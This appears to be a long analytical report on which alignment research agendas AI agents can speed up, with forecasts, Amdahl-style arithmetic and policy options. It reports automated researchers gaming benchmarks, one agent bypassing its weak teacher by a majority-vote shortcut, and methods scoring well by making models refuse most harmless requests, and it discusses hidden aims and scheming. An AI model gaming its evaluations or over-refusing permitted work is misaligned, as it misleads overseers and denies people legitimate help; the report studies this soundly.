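A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a flaw, such as a hidden aim, so they can study it. They choose the flaw, build training data that produces it, confirm that the model has it, and then test whether a detection method finds it. The feedback is good because the researchers know the right answer in advance.

Most of this work is coding and training. An agent that can find data to make a model more honest could probably also find data to make it less honest. But Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers did not test this, so the case for easy automation is an inference from similar work.

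The difficult part is judging whether an artificial flaw resembles one that would arise by itself. Suppose a method detects 19 of 20 hidden aims that researchers planted. An aim that developed gradually during ordinary training might look different inside the model, and the method might miss it every time. Testing the method on more models with the same kind of planted aim would measure its detection rate more precisely, but would not show whether it can detect aims that arise in ordinary training.

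### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge by themselves. One approach is debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. Another is weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for a person supervising a superhuman system.

As Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), AI agents did very well on an experimental version of the weak-to-strong problem. A weak model with half a billion parameters labelled which of two chat replies was better. A model with four billion parameters then had to learn from those labels, many of which were wrong. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

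PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student would score 80% with correct labels, and it actually scores 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, about seven times what two people would work in seven eight-hour days, so the gap is partly due to how cheap the agents' time is.

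Human direction helped more in Wen and colleagues' study than in Chen and colleagues'. When Wen and colleagues assigned each agent a different line of research, the agents improved faster and finished with a higher score. Agents without assignments soon converged on a few approaches. A little human work on choosing directions therefore still improved results, though the agents in the later study used a newer model and had a literature survey.

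The results did not carry over reliably. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another leading method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues adapted one of the agents' methods to Anthropic's own training system, using Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by half a point, within random error. They think they may not have found the best way to use the method. The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it could ignore the weak teacher.

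Wen and colleagues could discover all this because they had the correct labels, which someone supervising a superhuman system on a hard question would not have. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents can search for oversight methods, but weaker evidence that people will know whether those methods work when they need them. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

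Africa reports that Google DeepMind's work on debate has progressed slowly despite a very strong team with access to automation. The team ran into problems that were hard to foresee, such as errors that were too closely correlated across juries of AI judges. A debate also has many turns and gives only a sparse, unreliable signal of who deserved to win, so an agent learns less from each attempt.

### Alignment theory

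Theorists try to prove when a method of training or supervision will be safe, or to explain mathematically how models learn. They read, invent definitions, decide what to prove, and prove it. AI has recently become very good at writing the proofs. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) points out that superhuman mathematics research arrived before AI systems could act autonomously across the real world, and calls this order lucky for safety.

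Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded in 2026, bets on theory for a similar reason. Its founders argue that theory allows more automation because proofs filter out false progress well. A team that uses both proofs and experiments can reject an idea that fails either. Two of the founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, also worked with Bowkis and colleagues on the paper about why people may be unable to safely supervise automated alignment research. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time.

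Resolution's first results are impressive. In *Import AI 478*, Clark (2026) describes how one of its researchers had agents translate the proof of a major theorem, the resolution of singularities, into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The researcher and the agents first wrote a 112-page plan. One agent then directed others in carrying it out, and they produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has since used the result to extend singular learning theory, which relates the geometry of a model's possible errors to how well the model generalises.

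The agents had a known theorem and existing literature to follow, and a person had already decided that the theorem mattered for alignment. Resolution's founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models don't yet have the tacit knowledge of the best human researchers.

Informal proofs also need checking. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) observes that the bottleneck in economic theory is now trust instead of production, because a model will claim to prove a false theorem as readily as a true one. Lean removes most of that problem for proofs that agents can formalise, but it cannot detect when a correct theorem describes the wrong thing.

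Theorists can make some of their work easier to score. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure. *Competing with sampling* sets out a more specific goal that ARC adopted in 2025. The obvious way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on many random inputs, which gives ARC a clear standard to beat with methods that examine the network itself. ARC has also turned part of the problem into a public contest to estimate the outputs of small random networks.

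The narrower goal also helped with the conceptual work. ARC later reported that one guiding principle led to many concrete technical problems, and that solving them clarified the larger picture, which led to further technical progress. If agents can speed up the technical half of this cycle, theorists will learn sooner that a definition is unhelpful, but they will still have to think of a better one.

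### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the study of what an agent is and what it would mean for a powerful one to be safe, whatever it is made of. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes his work as reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He sees no use for experiments, because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and current models do not behave like them. Researchers in the field are also still working out which mathematical objects to study.

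Problem formulation therefore dominates, with very little feedback, and even instant proofs would leave most of the work still to do.

A critic replied to Altair that people and current AI models are both partly agents, so a good theory should make predictions about them that researchers can test. The critic added that most elegant mathematics never has a practical use. Another reader pointed to Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments, which began as theory. Both sides could be right about the history, since a method that usually fails can still produce a few very valuable ideas. But if most ideas fail and researchers can't identify the good ones by experiment, generating more ideas with AI will not help much.

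In March 2026, a researcher in the field reported that language models were most useful to his team for finding known facts, and sometimes for completing a dense but conceptually simple proof. He said they were almost always useless for anything new. This is one team's experience, and it predates the autumn's advances in mathematics.

### A forecast for ten research areas

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post from January 2026, compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research and forecasts the order in which AI would speed up their progress tenfold. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, giving higher ratings to areas that AI should speed up sooner.

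He gave the most weight, 2.5 each, to the quality of feedback and to how far labour, as opposed to compute, limits progress. Reliance on routine engineering instead of insight had a weight of 1.5, and short tasks had a weight of 1. The other factors were companies' economic incentives (0.5), the risk that scheming AI systems would sabotage the work (0.4), and the amount of available data (0.2). An area's score is the weighted average

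score = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

where r_k is its rating on factor k and w_k is that factor's weight.

The forecaster skimmed papers and read AI-written reports about daily work in each area before choosing his ratings. He then averaged them with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own a weight of five against three. The last column of the table shows each score recalculated without the compute factor.

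| Research area | Feedback rating | Compute rating | Score | Score without compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 | 5.2 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 | 4.8 |
| Interpretability | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 | 4.6 |
| Scalable oversight | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 | 3.9 |
| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 | 1.6 |
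| **Safety average** | 3.43 | 8.07 | 5.21 | 4.0 |
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act as an agent) | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 | 7.6 |
| Training efficiency | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 | 7.8 |
| Data generation | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 | 7.2 |
| Post-training methods | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 | 7.0 |
| Pre-training algorithms | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 | 6.7 |
| **Capabilities average** | 7.50 | 4.45 | 6.45 | 7.3 |

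The forecaster concluded that AI would speed up most capabilities research first. He spent about a week on the project and said that the results depend heavily on uncertain weights. Some objections to the model matter very little. For example, removing the risk of scheming changes the averages only to about 5.4 for safety and 6.3 for capabilities.

The compute factor matters much more. Theory gets the highest possible rating because it needs hardly any chips, and this rating supplies 72% of its weighted total. Without the compute factor, theory's score falls to 1.6, and every area of capabilities research scores above every area of safety research. Compute still deserves some weight because a chip shortage could hold back capabilities research. But METR found no sign that experiment compute would become a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next year, so weighting it as heavily as feedback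 looks excessive.

A weighted average also lets a high rating on one factor make up for a low rating on another, which contradicts the bottleneck argument. The compute rating describes how much extra labour would help, and most of the others describe whether AI can supply it. These should multiply each other, since a field that could use many more theorists gains nothing from AI agents that can't do theory. A weighted geometric mean of the same seven ratings, which penalises low ones more heavily, lowers the score for theory from 4.0 to 2.7 but the score for evaluations only from 5.9 to 5.4. Neither average predicts an actual speedup, because the ratings have no units and the model omits the time people spend on each component. The forecaster lists human bottlenecks among the things he left out.

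AI progress in mathematics has since made two of his ratings for theory look too low: 1.5 for reliance on insight and 2.1 for the length of its tasks. If both rose to 7, theory's overall score would be about 5.6, slightly above interpretability's. Without the compute factor, theory would score 3.8. Theory would still have by far the worst feedback of the ten areas, because a proof checker doesn't help anyone decide which theorem to prove.

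### A ranking that puts scalable oversight first

Later in 2026, someone moving into technical AI safety posted another ranking on the forum LessWrong. It put scalable oversight first, then interpretability, with dangerous-capability evaluations further down and agent foundations last. The writer rated each area out of 5 on feedback and on companies' economic incentive to automate it, and described the exercise as rough.

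The January forecast and the LessWrong ranking disagree partly because they are about different questions. The forecast is about a tenfold speedup, which can happen while people still do much of the work, whereas the ranking is about automating the whole research process with few or no people involved. Evaluations have many short, routine tasks, so AI can speed them up early even if people keep designing the tests.

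The two writers also rated the same factors differently. The January writer gave scalable oversight 4 out of 10 for economic incentive, while the LessWrong writer gave it 5 out of 5, reasoning that better oversight would let companies automate everything else. If the January forecast had used only feedback and incentive, weighted equally, its ratings would still have put evaluations ahead of scalable oversight. So most of the disagreement about oversight is about how much companies want it.

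The LessWrong writer ranked scalable oversight first because of its value to the other areas, even though interpretability's total of 9 out of 10 was one point higher. That value is a good reason for companies to try to automate oversight, but not a reason to expect them to succeed. The writer acknowledged that automating oversight may be circular, since researchers may need good oversight before they can safely automate research on it. Interpretability's perfect rating for feedback fits steering experiments much better than attempts to explain a whole model.

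Despite their differences, both writers put theoretical work at the bottom because it is so hard to check.

### Long tasks in capabilities research

A reader of the January forecast argued that capabilities research could become harder to automate as models improve. Researchers have to measure a model's capability to tell whether a new training method has improved it. If the model can already do most week-long tasks, a direct test takes a very long time to give a useful signal. Researchers must then either speed up the test or find a quicker proxy that predicts its result.

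Alignment researchers already have to use proxies because the most direct tests are unsafe, and many of these proxies take little time. The reader thought much alignment research could therefore continue with tasks that take minutes or hours.

Within capabilities research, the argument applies mainly to post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding. Someone who makes training cheaper without changing the model doesn't need to measure its capability again, and pre-training researchers can use a quick measure of how well a model predicts text. METR's need for a harder set of tasks in 2026 gives the argument some support.

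The problem would have to be severe to reverse the forecast. If feedback in those three areas became as poor as the average for safety research, the capabilities average would fall from 6.45 to about 5.8, still above the safety average of 5.21. A short alignment test also helps only if it predicts how a model will behave over a long period. If agents behave well for an hour but not for a month, alignment researchers will need long tests too.

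### How exposed each agenda is

The exposures in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Agenda | Dominant human component | Quality of feedback | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against measured failures | Formulation: choosing what to measure | Good while the benchmarks are sound | Low |
| Model organisms | Formulation: choosing a realistic flaw | Good for planted flaws, poor for natural ones | Low to medium |
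| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Formulation and interpretation | Good when a model succeeds, poor when it fails | Medium |
| Interpretability | Interpretation | Good on proxy tasks, poor for complete explanations | Medium |
| Scalable oversight | Formulation and interpretation | Good when researchers know the answer, poor when they don't | Medium to high |
| Alignment theory | Formulation and choosing directions | Excellent for proofs, poor for definitions | High |
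| Agent foundations | Formulation | Very poor | Very high |

Every agenda contains some work that AI can do quickly, and an agenda's exposure can change. Interpretability became less exposed when researchers adopted proxy tasks, and ARC did something similar for part of its theory. Moving to measurable questions has a downside if it leads researchers to neglect questions that matter more.

### Whether the exposed agendas matter most

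A reader of the LessWrong ranking objected that the parts of alignment that are hardest to automate also seem to be the most important. Several organisations that work on theory agree. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls its agenda an ambitious bet that attacks "the core difficulties in alignment head-on". Resolution's founders think the empirical work at AI companies is unlikely to give good reason for confidence before a superintelligence is trained. They want principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also do so in situations researchers cannot control.

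These organisations depend on funding for theoretical work, so their agreement is weak evidence that such work is essential, but their argument for it is stronger. A benchmark can only sample situations that researchers are able to create, and the most important alignment failures may be unsafe to create. Running more automated experiments on the same kinds of situation would not cover those failures. Resolution admits, however, that it knows of no theoretical approach that is very likely to succeed by itself, and its proofs will be about simplified systems.

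Wen and colleagues are more hopeful about measurable work. They think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers make progress on problems that nobody can score directly, because a weak supervisor who could get good work out of a stronger model could also use it for theory. On this view, the exposed agendas need not move quickly at first, because work on the measurable agendas would eventually make the exposed ones easier to automate. The failure to get a clear improvement with Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a general solution is still some way off.

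The disagreement is partly about whether one agenda can replace another. Suppose safely building a superintelligence requires both a training method and a theory of when it works. Without AI, the method would take two years and the theory four, with separate teams working in parallel. If AI speeds up work on the method eightfold and work on the theory twofold, the method is ready in three months but the theory still takes two years, so the whole effort is only twice as fast. If extensive testing can replace the theory, nobody has to wait two years for it.

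Cotton-Barratt takes a position between these views. He thinks that automating conceptual research well would roughly amount to "winning" on alignment, because a system that could do this could also plan the rest of the work. Empirical research and direct alignment work are then mainly for "not losing", which means keeping AI systems safe enough to avoid catastrophe until conceptual research catches up. This measurable work would have to keep succeeding on each new generation of models, but it would not have to solve alignment for good.

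Suppose current methods have a 95% chance of carrying over to each new generation, independently of the others. They would then have a 77% chance of carrying over five times in a row, and only a 60% chance of carrying over ten times in a row. Even if measurable work is enough for now, faster progress on the exposed agendas would therefore make catastrophe less likely, because current methods would have to carry over to fewer generations.

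## Ways to loosen the limit

In the 100-hour example, the three slow components take 30 of the remaining 33.25 hours. A team can reduce those hours by cutting the work that needs judgement (f_i in the formula), making judgement faster (s_i), or spending less time checking (v_i). Its organisation can also put more people on the slow components or remove delays that the formula leaves out. If alignment research is still too slow, companies can give it more time by slowing capabilities research.

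### Turning judgements into measurements

The January 2026 forecast *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* found that safety research lags furthest behind on feedback. It therefore recommends making more safety problems scorable by building model organisms, experiments that compare oversight methods, and simulated contests between attackers and defenders.

A good benchmark lets many teams reuse one team's judgement. Suppose a new deception benchmark saves each later team five of its ten remaining hours of formulation, which cuts the project to 28.25 hours and raises its speedup from 3.0 to 3.5. If the benchmark took 500 hours to build, it would take 100 projects to save that much time, which is a lot for a human team but not for a fleet of agents.

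Chen and colleagues suggest automating some of this work too. Given a few examples of a newly discovered failure, a program would generate a realistic test that reliably triggers it and that the model can't easily recognise as a test. They also propose training a model on the failures of earlier generations to predict which failures the next will show. But there are few generations to learn from, and a new kind of failure may not resemble the old ones.

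The main risk is that agents optimise the benchmark without fixing the failure. Chen and colleagues showed this by having a team of automated alignment researchers (AARs) work on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the AARs had not seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

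In a repeat of the experiment on jailbreaks, each of three teams of eight AARs optimised a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. The median AAR's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks, but the winning methods barely changed the average score on tests their teams had not optimised. Many methods gained points by making the model refuse more. On two of the benchmarks, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% and 95% of the gap, compared with 29% and 43% for methods that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

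Using several benchmarks at once produced methods that generalised, but further optimisation seems to have diminishing returns. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different places on the leaderboard. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
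| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods at the top of the benchmarks performed almost the same in the audits as methods in the middle. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per failure, so they cannot tell whether the gains stop or just slow down. If the pattern holds, a team should stop optimising earlier and spend the time on new benchmarks. That would bring back some of the human work that the benchmarks were meant to save.

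Researchers can also write detailed project proposals now for future models to carry out. This moves the human work to a time when there is less pressure, but does not reduce it. If the example team formulated its problem and chose its direction before a powerful model arrived, only 13.25 hours of work would remain afterwards. But some proposals will go out of date, and early results often change the research question.

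Proposals are probably most useful when they define a question and a way to measure the answer. Suggesting a method seems to add little. In one experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each AAR in a team of five a different human idea. These teams began with a wider range of methods than teams whose members shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and they did no better in the end.

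### Training models to make better judgements

A developer could train a model directly on conceptual research, with people rating its work. However, the model would learn the raters' mistakes on tasks that people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues see two main alternatives: training on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over, or using scalable oversight to improve the ratings.

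One example of an easier task is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. A model that does this well may have learned what makes other models honest, which could help it with the harder task of designing a new experiment to test for honesty. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the model will only have learned to predict the results of flawed tests. Developers also cannot measure whether the skill carried over unless they can already judge the new experiment.

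Some people expect that training models on a widening range of checkable tasks will eventually improve their judgement on fuzzy ones, since models already do well at writing, which is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can easily tell good writing from bad, so developers had reliable ratings to train on, but they don't have such ratings for safety assessments.

Researchers can use finished projects as a partial test for better judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes and meeting records from the first part of a project that ended after the model's training data did, then comparing the agent's next steps with the human team's. Another option is to test whether AI help brings a non-specialist's answers closer to a specialist's on questions that only the specialist can judge unaided.

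Both tests need records that researchers rarely publish. The January forecaster recommends releasing internal notes, failed experiments and transcripts of brainstorming sessions, which could also serve as training data. This would take few resources and help address the shortage of examples showing how researchers choose questions, but it is unknown how much it would improve a model's judgement.

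### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight could make checking faster or more accurate. Most of the recent evidence concerns debate between AI systems, usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 with human and AI judges. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

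Judges still make many errors after a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It also rose on related topics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase was far from statistically significant. When weaker language models were the judges, the effect of debate ranged from a clear improvement to a decline. These mixed results are a problem for automation because people do not have time to judge every debate.

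*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about a narrower use, in which a weak judge sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict is used as a training signal. Debate may not be the best format, though. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), judges were more accurate in 10 of 12 conditions when the two models tried to resolve their disagreement than when they debated. The form of the help matters, because earlier work described in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that simply showing people a model's output is often ineffective.

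Supervision also gets harder as the supervised systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which every method's success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system.

Overall safety assessments pose another problem for debate. Debate works by breaking a claim into steps, so that a judge needs to check only the disputed one. This suits a deductive argument, in which the conclusion is true if every step is. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain findings whose errors may be related, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method combines such findings well. In the example of the ten papers that share one assumption, ten separate debates could correctly find that each paper was sound,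 but someone who treated the verdicts as independent would still put the risk of scheming at 0.01% instead of 1.1%.

Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and its accuracy would be the new studies' score. But the score measures how faithfully the new studies represent the old ones, so studies that reproduced a mistake shared by the original papers would also score well. Someone would still have to look for the assumption behind the mistake.

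### Moving people to the slow components

Organisations can reassign people without waiting for better models. Africa recommends that the field stop paying for implementation capacity. He wants his own team to focus on formulation and strategic judgement while building tools to hand over routine work. He wants funders to support formulation and open-ended technical research.

The benefit depends on how many people can do the slow work. In the earlier example of a 20-person team, nine people worked on the three slow components and eleven on coding and literature. If the nine can cover for one another, they can handle 30 projects a year with AI help. The team can finish 40 if three of the other eleven learn the slow work, and 60 if nine of the eleven do.

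The field is small. An older forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical safety. That number has probably grown, but it includes many people whose main skill is running experiments. Africa reports that Google DeepMind had trouble filling positions in theory research. He does not estimate how long it takes to train someone in formulation or strategic judgement. The safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues had up to four years of experience and still barely agreed on which proposals were better, so a short course is unlikely to be enough.

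Ending support for implementation could also leave fewer researchers with good judgement in the future, because many develop it by running experiments and seeing which ones fail. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this argument about the whole economy. In its mathematical model, automating routine work gives people less experience, which erodes their later ability to check that work. In the same model, experts who check AI work leave corrections and reviews that developers can use to automate more of the checking. That is bad for the experts' wages, but it could help alignment research if the resulting systems judge well.

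Funders could avoid part of this problem by paying junior researchers to run small projects with AI agents under an experienced supervisor. The junior researchers would see many more results than earlier trainees did, but the supervisor's time would become scarce.

It also matters where in a project people spend their time. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested a human approval step in AI-assisted social science. Three experts assessed the output of 280 runs without knowing which set-up had produced it. A run counted as a success if the person in charge noticed a design flaw and refused to approve publication. This is a sensible way to measure whether bad research gets out, but a person who rejected everything would also do well on it, so an alignment team also needs to know how much good research gets through.

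### Changing how institutions work

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck in alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity, not only on better models. It criticises the assumption that the productivity of alignment research depends mainly on AI capabilities and will therefore grow along with the risks. Some forecasters have concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, organisations that wait for that period will probably start too late.

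Amdahl's law can include such delays if one counts elapsed time. Suppose the 100-hour project also involved 50 hours of waiting for approvals, model access and chips. AI would cut the total from 150 hours to 83.25, a speedup of only 1.8. Halving the wait would save another 25 hours, compared with 15 from doubling the speed of all three slow components.

There is some evidence that organisation matters. Africa reports that Anthropic blamed missing context and tools when it examined what still prevented AI from doing more of its staff's work. The company responded with shared documents and better tooling, and made videos of Claude doing tasks so the work was easier to check. These were practical problems that a company could fix fairly quickly.

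Research culture may be slower to change. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that mainstream AI research involves little independent verification and gives researchers weak incentives to publish negative results or look for flaws in one another's work. Mainstream research also tends to report average performance, while a safety assessment depends on rare failures. Agents could make replication much easier, but a journal or company would still have to reward the people who organise it.

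Better institutions would not fix every slow component. Models designed useless AI evaluations for METR, and agents with ample time and money produced weak papers for Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues. Poor judgement explains these failures better than institutional barriers do. Both kinds of bottleneck can exist at once, and removing delays could also do harm if some of the waiting is for independent review.

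### Buying time

Slowing capabilities research would reduce the speedup that alignment research needs. Suppose aligning the next generation of models would take 24 months without AI help, and developers expect to finish that generation in six months. Alignment research would have to go four times faster, but the team in the example is only three times faster. Delaying the new generation by two months would close the gap, while making coding instantaneous would raise the team's speedup only to 3.2.

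The January forecaster suggests a milder measure, in which a company uses each new model only for safety research for a month before using it for capabilities research. If a company builds three models a year and each makes research 20% faster than the last did, capabilities research would lose about two weeks' work a year. The delay would matter more if a model were a large improvement, or if the company also gave safety teams most of its research chips for that month.

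Companies could also reserve computing power for safety. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to reserve a fifth. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models where the chips should come from. In the main scenario, a company devotes 50% of its computing power to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Taking chips from customers, and using more of them for safety early on, reduces that chance to 51%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

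These risks are assumptions, so the results are useful mainly for comparing policies. Early spending works better because safety knowledge reduces all later risk. The best source of chips depends on the company. Taking them from capabilities research becomes better for customers once that research uses more than about 64% of the total. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to uses other than paying customers.

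Gan's model assumes that more computing power produces more safety knowledge. This is reasonable for training against measured failures, but extra chips do little for a team that is waiting for someone to define deceptive alignment. In the model, slowing capabilities research becomes more attractive when much safety progress happens without dedicated chips, because slowing gives that progress more time. The bottleneck argument is therefore a reason to prefer slowing capabilities research over reserving computing power for safety, at least for the agendas that depend most on judgement. Carlsmith also thinks restraint on capabilities matters even if AI can automate alignment research.

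Both policies are hard to enforce. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. An outside monitor can detect large training runs, and a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but distinguishing safety research from capabilities research is harder.

### Effects on capabilities research

Many of these measures would speed up capabilities research too. Suppose a new tool makes alignment research 20% faster but also brings the next generation forward by the same factor. In the 24-month example, alignment researchers would need 6.7 months but have only five, so they would finish three-quarters of the work in time, the same share as without the tool. The effects in this table are judgements and have not been measured.

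| Measure | Likely effect on capabilities research |
|---|---|
| Alignment benchmarks and model organisms | Small, unless they also help companies make more useful products |
| Written proposals for alignment projects | Small |
| Training models in research judgement | Large, because the same skill helps choose capabilities experiments |
| Scalable oversight | Large, because it improves training on any task that is hard to judge |
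| Moving alignment researchers to the slow components | Very small |
| Shared tools and fewer delays | Large if the whole company uses them, small if only safety teams do |
| Early model access for safety teams | Slows it slightly |
| Reserved computing power | None if customers give up the chips, slower if capabilities teams do |

The January forecaster recognises this risk but still favours building tools for automated safety research, expecting them to help safety much more than capabilities. This is most plausible for tools designed for tasks specific to alignment, such as auditing a model for hidden aims. Better general judgement could shorten the slow components more than any other measure here, but a company would also have strong reasons to use it for capabilities research.
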